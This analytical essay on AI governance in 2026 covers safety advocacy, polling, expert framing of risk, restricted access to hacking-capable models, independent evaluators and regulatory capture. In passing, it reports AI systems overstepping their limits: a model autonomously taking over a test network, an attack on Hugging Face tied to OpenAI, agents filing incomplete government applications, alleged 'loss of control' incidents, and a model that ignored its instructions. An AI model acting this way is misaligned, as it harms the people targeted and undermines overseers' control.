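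British campaigners have used the same route. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that his group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. That is an impressive result for cold emails, but the two houses of Parliament have well over a thousand members.

The comparison with Lenin can be tested against his record. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote for Russia's Constituent Assembly in 1917, and they dissolved it in January 1918 after it had met for one day. By contrast, when California's governor vetoed the strictest bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, several of the groups behind it supported a weaker one the next year. These groups also do not dominate their allies. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres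 in spring 2026, and Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes people worried about catastrophe as a "very junior partner" in that coalition, behind environmental and labour groups with more voters.

Some individuals may not accept such limits. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about the risk of extinction from AI. He had also reportedly posted on the forum of PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack and all other violence.

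Sankar's comparison fits some founders of AI companies better than it fits the lobbyists. According to The Economist's October leader in the Hindustan Times, effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic in the belief that people who understood AI's dangers should control its development, though no legislature gave them that job. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is unclear whether its institutions "possess the maturity to wield it", yet his company continues to build the technology. According to the leader, the founders have probably sped AI up by creating more laboratories and so more competition.

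Developers also impose risks on people who never consented. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test. A defender of the companies could correctly answer that drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and that imposing a risk differs from giving orders. But almost everybody benefits from roads, and elected governments decide who may drive and how fast, whereas AI companies have set most of the limits on AI development themselves. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, objects that public debate takes for granted that AI will transform work, the economy and world politics, and that everyone else can only adapt. People who call superintelligence inevitable sound more like the old vanguard, which claimed to know history's inevitable course, than people who want to stop it do.

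### What the polls support

Polls give the advocates some democratic backing. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, who shares the advocates' fears, collects several poll results from after Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

| What American respondents considered | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% think it very or somewhat likely | David Shor |
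| Whether AI will cause widespread job losses in the next five to ten years | 80% think it very or somewhat likely | David Shor |
| Whether to slow or stop AI development | Nearly 80% in favour | A national poll that Polymarket publicised |
| How important AI is compared with other issues | 22nd of 39, about level with crime | David Shor |

Shor also found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after respondents heard about the risk from China. Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down.

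These results make it hard to maintain that only a tiny sect wants restrictions, but they are weaker evidence for any particular law. Someone who wants to slow AI down because of electricity bills may have no interest in testing models for hacking, and a voter who ranks AI 22nd may not have thought about either. Respondents also answered during weeks when AI researchers were warning on television that everyone might die. The polls recorded either a sensible response to new information or the spread of a mistake, depending on whether those warnings were accurate.

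### Who frames the question

The critics' best reply is that experts helped create the public support for restrictions. Even when a legislature makes the final decision, experts have usually chosen the question and the tests.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argue in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in Science, that no group of experts, and especially not technologists alone, should decide which risks count, which harms matter and whose values a safe system should follow. They also argue that safety depends as much on the institutions around a system as on its design, so fixing the model may solve only part of the problem. Neither argument implies that the risk of extinction is small.

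In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked in the field, argue that the most influential way of studying existential risk combines the study of extinction with transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, a set of beliefs that few people hold. A definition can include such beliefs without readers noticing. Bostrom's 2013 paper, for example, counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. By that definition, a world that voted to live comfortably for a million years without superintelligence could count as a catastrophe, and an expert who reported the "existential risk" of such a vote would be presenting a moral opinion as a measurement. Cremer and Kemp want the field to separate moral questions from questions about risk and let the public help answer them. Cremer later wrote that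 the two had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish and whether doing so would lose them funding.

Choosing a test for dangerous models also involves a moral judgement, even when everybody agrees on the danger. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be.

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
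|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models it misses | 5 | 20 |
| Safe models it blocks | 180 | 18 |

The strict test blocks an additional 15 dangerous models and 162 safe ones. A computer scientist can measure these rates, but she cannot determine from them whether blocking about 11 safe models for each dangerous one is worthwhile. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would keep their moratorium until legislation ensures that AI is "safe and effective", but their bill defines neither word, so the decision will largely be made by whoever defines them.

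Venkatesh Rao, an essayist with many friends among the rationalists, thinks effective altruists are especially bad at noticing such choices. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) says they are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but poor at doubting the model itself. A forecaster may carefully lower a probability from 80 to 60 per cent without asking what counts as value, or who is entitled to set the priorities. This fairly describes much writing about existential risk. But Rao's objection applies to every method of setting priorities, including a finance ministry's, and he gives legislators, who still have to vote on something, little help in deciding when they have doubted a model enough.

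Effective altruists fear that a powerful machine could pursue a single, fatally wrong objective, and The Economist's editorial warns that a small group of people could do the same. The comparison is apt. People worry about a misaligned superintelligence mainly because nobody could correct it, whereas voters can replace a government and a court can strike down a rule. Experts are also more dangerous when their decisions are hard to reverse, so a law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it deserves less suspicion than a permanent agency that relies on secret evidence.

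Urgency makes such checks harder to keep. Common Dreams reports Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If he is right, waiting for a long public inquiry could be fatal. But legislators in a hurry tend to adopt whatever text advocates and companies have ready.

Other critics accept that experts should regulate AI but want different experts. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) praises the slow process by which aviation engineers worked out rules for drones, then imagines the same job in the hands of bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people. The satire is partly fair, since specialists in fraud, labour and computer security know things that forecasters of extinction do not. But aviation engineers had decades of crashes to study, and nobody has a comparable record for machines that act on their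 own. Replacing the forecasters with these specialists would therefore improve some rules, but the hardest ones would still rest on guesswork.

Outsiders can sometimes change how experts run tests. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Some of them taught themselves how clinical trials worked, won places on the committees that planned them, and persuaded researchers to admit patients they would once have excluded. They succeeded partly because they could read the same trial results as the experts. Patients who thought a safety test was needlessly keeping a medical AI model from them would have a harder time, because the company that built the model would hold most of the evidence.

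## Restricted access, outside audits and commercial interest

An AI company usually has both the power to restrict its model and most of the evidence about it. In 2026, companies decided who could use the models best at hacking, and they bargained with nonprofits, consultants and the White House over who would check their work. Nearly everyone involved stood to gain or lose from the outcome, including the people who accuse AI safety of serving commercial interests.

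### Access to the hacking models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to about forty other organisations that maintain critical software. No law required the restriction, and no public body approved the list. Organisations that Anthropic left out could ask again but had no regulator to appeal to.

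Outside tests supported Anthropic's caution. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and the model completed all of them in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result applies best to poorly guarded targets. The Week's *AI: The White House’s policy pivot* quotes a Bloomberg columnist's claim that the institute was the only government agency Anthropic trusted with the model. A senior American official calls Mythos a "red flashing light" in *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times.

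How much the excluded organisations lost depends on whose software they use. When a partner repairs a flaw in a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including hospitals without access to the model. But a regional bank without access can't use the model to check its own payment software. Smaller security firms were also at a disadvantage to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, competitors that could learn from the model first. Anthropic had a good defensive reason to start with companies whose software reaches billions of people, but those companies are also the customers an AI developer would most want.

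OpenAI restricted tasks instead of customers in the public version of GPT-6 Astra, and reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group that it chose. Most customers therefore lose nothing. The restrictions hurt people such as freelance researchers who test clients' systems, because the model refuses the restricted tasks no matter who asks.

In May Trump was about to sign an order for an extended official review of new models. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March, talked him out of it in a last-minute call. Trump signed a more limited order in June, which Fortune (2026) describes as a voluntary collaboration with the companies, so companies still decide whether to release their models.

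### Whether safety rules would close open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose or monitor the model's users. Critics therefore expect safety rules to end open-weight models. Dossier, a newsletter hostile to effective altruism, accuses activists and companies such as Anthropic of declaring war on open-source developers and wanting to become "permanent gatekeepers".

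The laws passed so far do not fit this description. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk lets developers publish model weights. Even the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 required developers to be able to shut down a model's copies only if they controlled them. The bill's sponsor had amended it to meet this objection.

A future law could have a much bigger effect, depending on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months on its index of benchmark results. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a longer estimate from Amodei, who thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones. The two figures measure different things, and benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model whose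 developers trained it to do well on them.

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model above some level of hacking skill unless its safeguards hold, and a closed model reaches that level in January 2027. If open models lag by three to twelve months, they would reach it between April 2027 and January 2028. The closed developer could keep selling monitored access, while an American open developer would have to stop publishing models above the threshold and a Chinese one would not. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company would then have to use an older model or a Chinese one. Dossier is wrong that this has already happened, but a strict threshold would give closed companies a real advantage, whether or not lawmakers intended it.

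### The proposals to slow the frontier

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan that Anthropic could not complete alone. Each company would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed itself to the first step. The second is legally awkward because competitors that agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination would need government support, which the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had already requested in July.

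A company that asks the state to help it and its competitors slow down invites suspicion. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that the requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it.

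The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only companies at the frontier. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. A qualified agency would decide how capable a model must be before better safeguards become mandatory, but Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except in safety work.

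Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than the proposed legal minimum. The law would make everyone wait four to six times as long. A sceptic will conclude that the company wants restraint mainly for others, but the gap also fits a sincere wish for a rule that binds everyone, because Anthropic could lose its lead if it waited 90 days alone.

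Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a good objection, since officials who can stop a training run can also use that power to help a friend. American companies can normally challenge an agency's decision in court, but a 90-day wait might be over before a judge ruled on it. Other critics find the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026), the new Democratic majority in Congress has improved the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it.

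### Professional auditors or nonprofits

Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. Sacks objected on X that METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent, and later said on his podcast that professional auditors, not nonprofits, should supervise AI. According to World Journal's Chinese summary of a Washington Post report, other Trump allies in the technology industry want the largest American consulting firms to do the work.

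Sacks is right about METR's ties to AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to withdraw. METR is also small, and a big consultancy could at least send more people. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a colleague from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material to read that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

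Being a professional does not make an auditor independent. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic chose as an evaluator on 18 September, might not pass a similar rule. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company wants pooled or government funds to cover it in the long run. Also on 18 September,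 more than 100 researchers, including Hinton, wrote that evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they examine. METR comes closer than Accenture to meeting that standard because it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it does worse on Gyges's test.

The evaluators' contracts matter at least as much as their friendships. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes those OpenAI announced on 16 November.

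| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's consent, though Anthropic can require it to redact narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | What a limited review requires | Findings that Anthropic has approved |
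| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, but nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-like access, but OpenAI's terms fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. OpenAI's staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three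 employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them told reporters they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR can publish a damning report and publicly object to a redaction it thinks unjustified, but it cannot make Anthropic change anything. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at will. The same would be true of Accenture, so replacing nonprofits with professionals would not fix the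 main weakness.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a committee of their own directors review compliance by that January date. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", so a company would not break the law by missing a deadline. Avani Desai sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the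 auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she discloses that her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she too would profit from stricter requirements.

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend what the government should do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. But opponents of a slowdown have a large share of the seats. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Emil Michael, who blamed a dystopian ideology for the calls to slow down, as a vice chair and Sacks as an external participant. At its first meeting, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study the risks,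 according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Sacks co-chairs that council, whose members include Andreessen, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg.

The task force may still recommend binding rules. Clayton is considering requiring companies to report incidents. He cites Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of hacking by AI products, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

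ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit comes after the damage and may take years, but it offers more safeguards than any evaluator's contract, because the state has to prove its allegations, OpenAI can answer them in public, and the loser can appeal.

### Baptists and bootleggers

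Regulatory capture can happen without anybody lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists wanted people to drink less, and the bootleggers wanted a day without competition from legal sellers. The Baptists made the law respectable, so politicians could pass it without mentioning who profited. Andreessen applied the model to AI in 2023, casting people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers.

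Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model is useful mainly for predicting the details of a law. Bootleggers gained from a ban on Sunday sales but would have lost their customers if people had stopped drinking. If AI companies are behaving like bootleggers, the rules they support should hurt their rivals more than themselves. The model does not imply that the Baptists were wrong about drink, so it is not evidence that AI is safe.

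Fixed compliance costs can favour large companies over small ones. Suppose every developer must pay $20 million a year for audits. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. Le Pogam fears that established companies with many lawyers will write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. Recent laws mostly avoid burdening small firms by exempting them. California's 2025 law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A challenger that grew past that threshold would still face costs that the leaders had already absorbed.

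The companies' political record partly fits the model. Anthropic supported the 2025 California law, and tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* notes that OpenAI said it was pleased with the law and Meta called it a step in the right direction. A rule that rivals all welcome probably costs them little. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's total, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. But most of the money went towards fewer rules, since Meta and Google spent more on lobbying than Anthropic, and by October 2025 technology companies had put over $100 million into political committees that favour the industry.

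The details of Amodei's proposed law fit the bootlegger model less well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable, whereas a bootlegger would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and protect him from lawsuits. Amodei's rules would also let a regulator stop Anthropic's own training runs.

Anthropic has also made some sacrifices already. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, nearly half of a three-month lead, and put new frontier releases on hold. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors may not have considered this much of a sacrifice, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. OpenAI gave up revenue when it shelved its successor to Astra, but a model that ignored its instructions might have cost it more in lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) seems right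 to conclude that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

The charge of capture is much stronger against the voluntary audits. OpenAI chose its own auditors, agreed the scope with them and approves which staff they may interview. Sacks, who makes the charge most often, prefers professional auditors and existing liability law to new regulation. His approach would leave the companies with most of this control.

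The same test applies to the critics.

| Who | What they want | How they could gain | What fits badly with self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Binding tests and waiting periods at the frontier | It keeps its lead, and new rivals face higher costs | It would stay liable, and states could add stricter rules |
| Sacks | Existing liability law and professional auditors | His venture firm has stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups | He holds AI companies responsible for controlling their products |
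| Huang | Each company decides what is safe to release | Faster AI development sells more Nvidia chips | He says companies should not release products they doubt |
| METR | Deep access to AI companies | It gains influence and prominence | It takes no money from those companies |

The Office of Government Ethics made Sacks's firm sell some but not all of its AI investments, and Hindustan Times reports that some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. A financial interest doesn't refute Sacks's arguments or those of Anthropic's Amodei. Opponents of regulation also have their Baptists, the programmers and academics who sincerely believe that research should be open and who would gain nothing from Nvidia's profits.

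Their coalition won an important dispute in 2026. Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body to set safety standards, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and many executives supported him. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each told Trump that they were worried about who would run it, and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their concern was reasonable, since an industry can easily capture a regulator it funds. But Zuckerberg and Musk compete with those three companies, and Huang sells chips to the whole industry. Trump dropped the plan after these private conversations, in which neither small developers nor the victims of AI attacks had any chance to reply.
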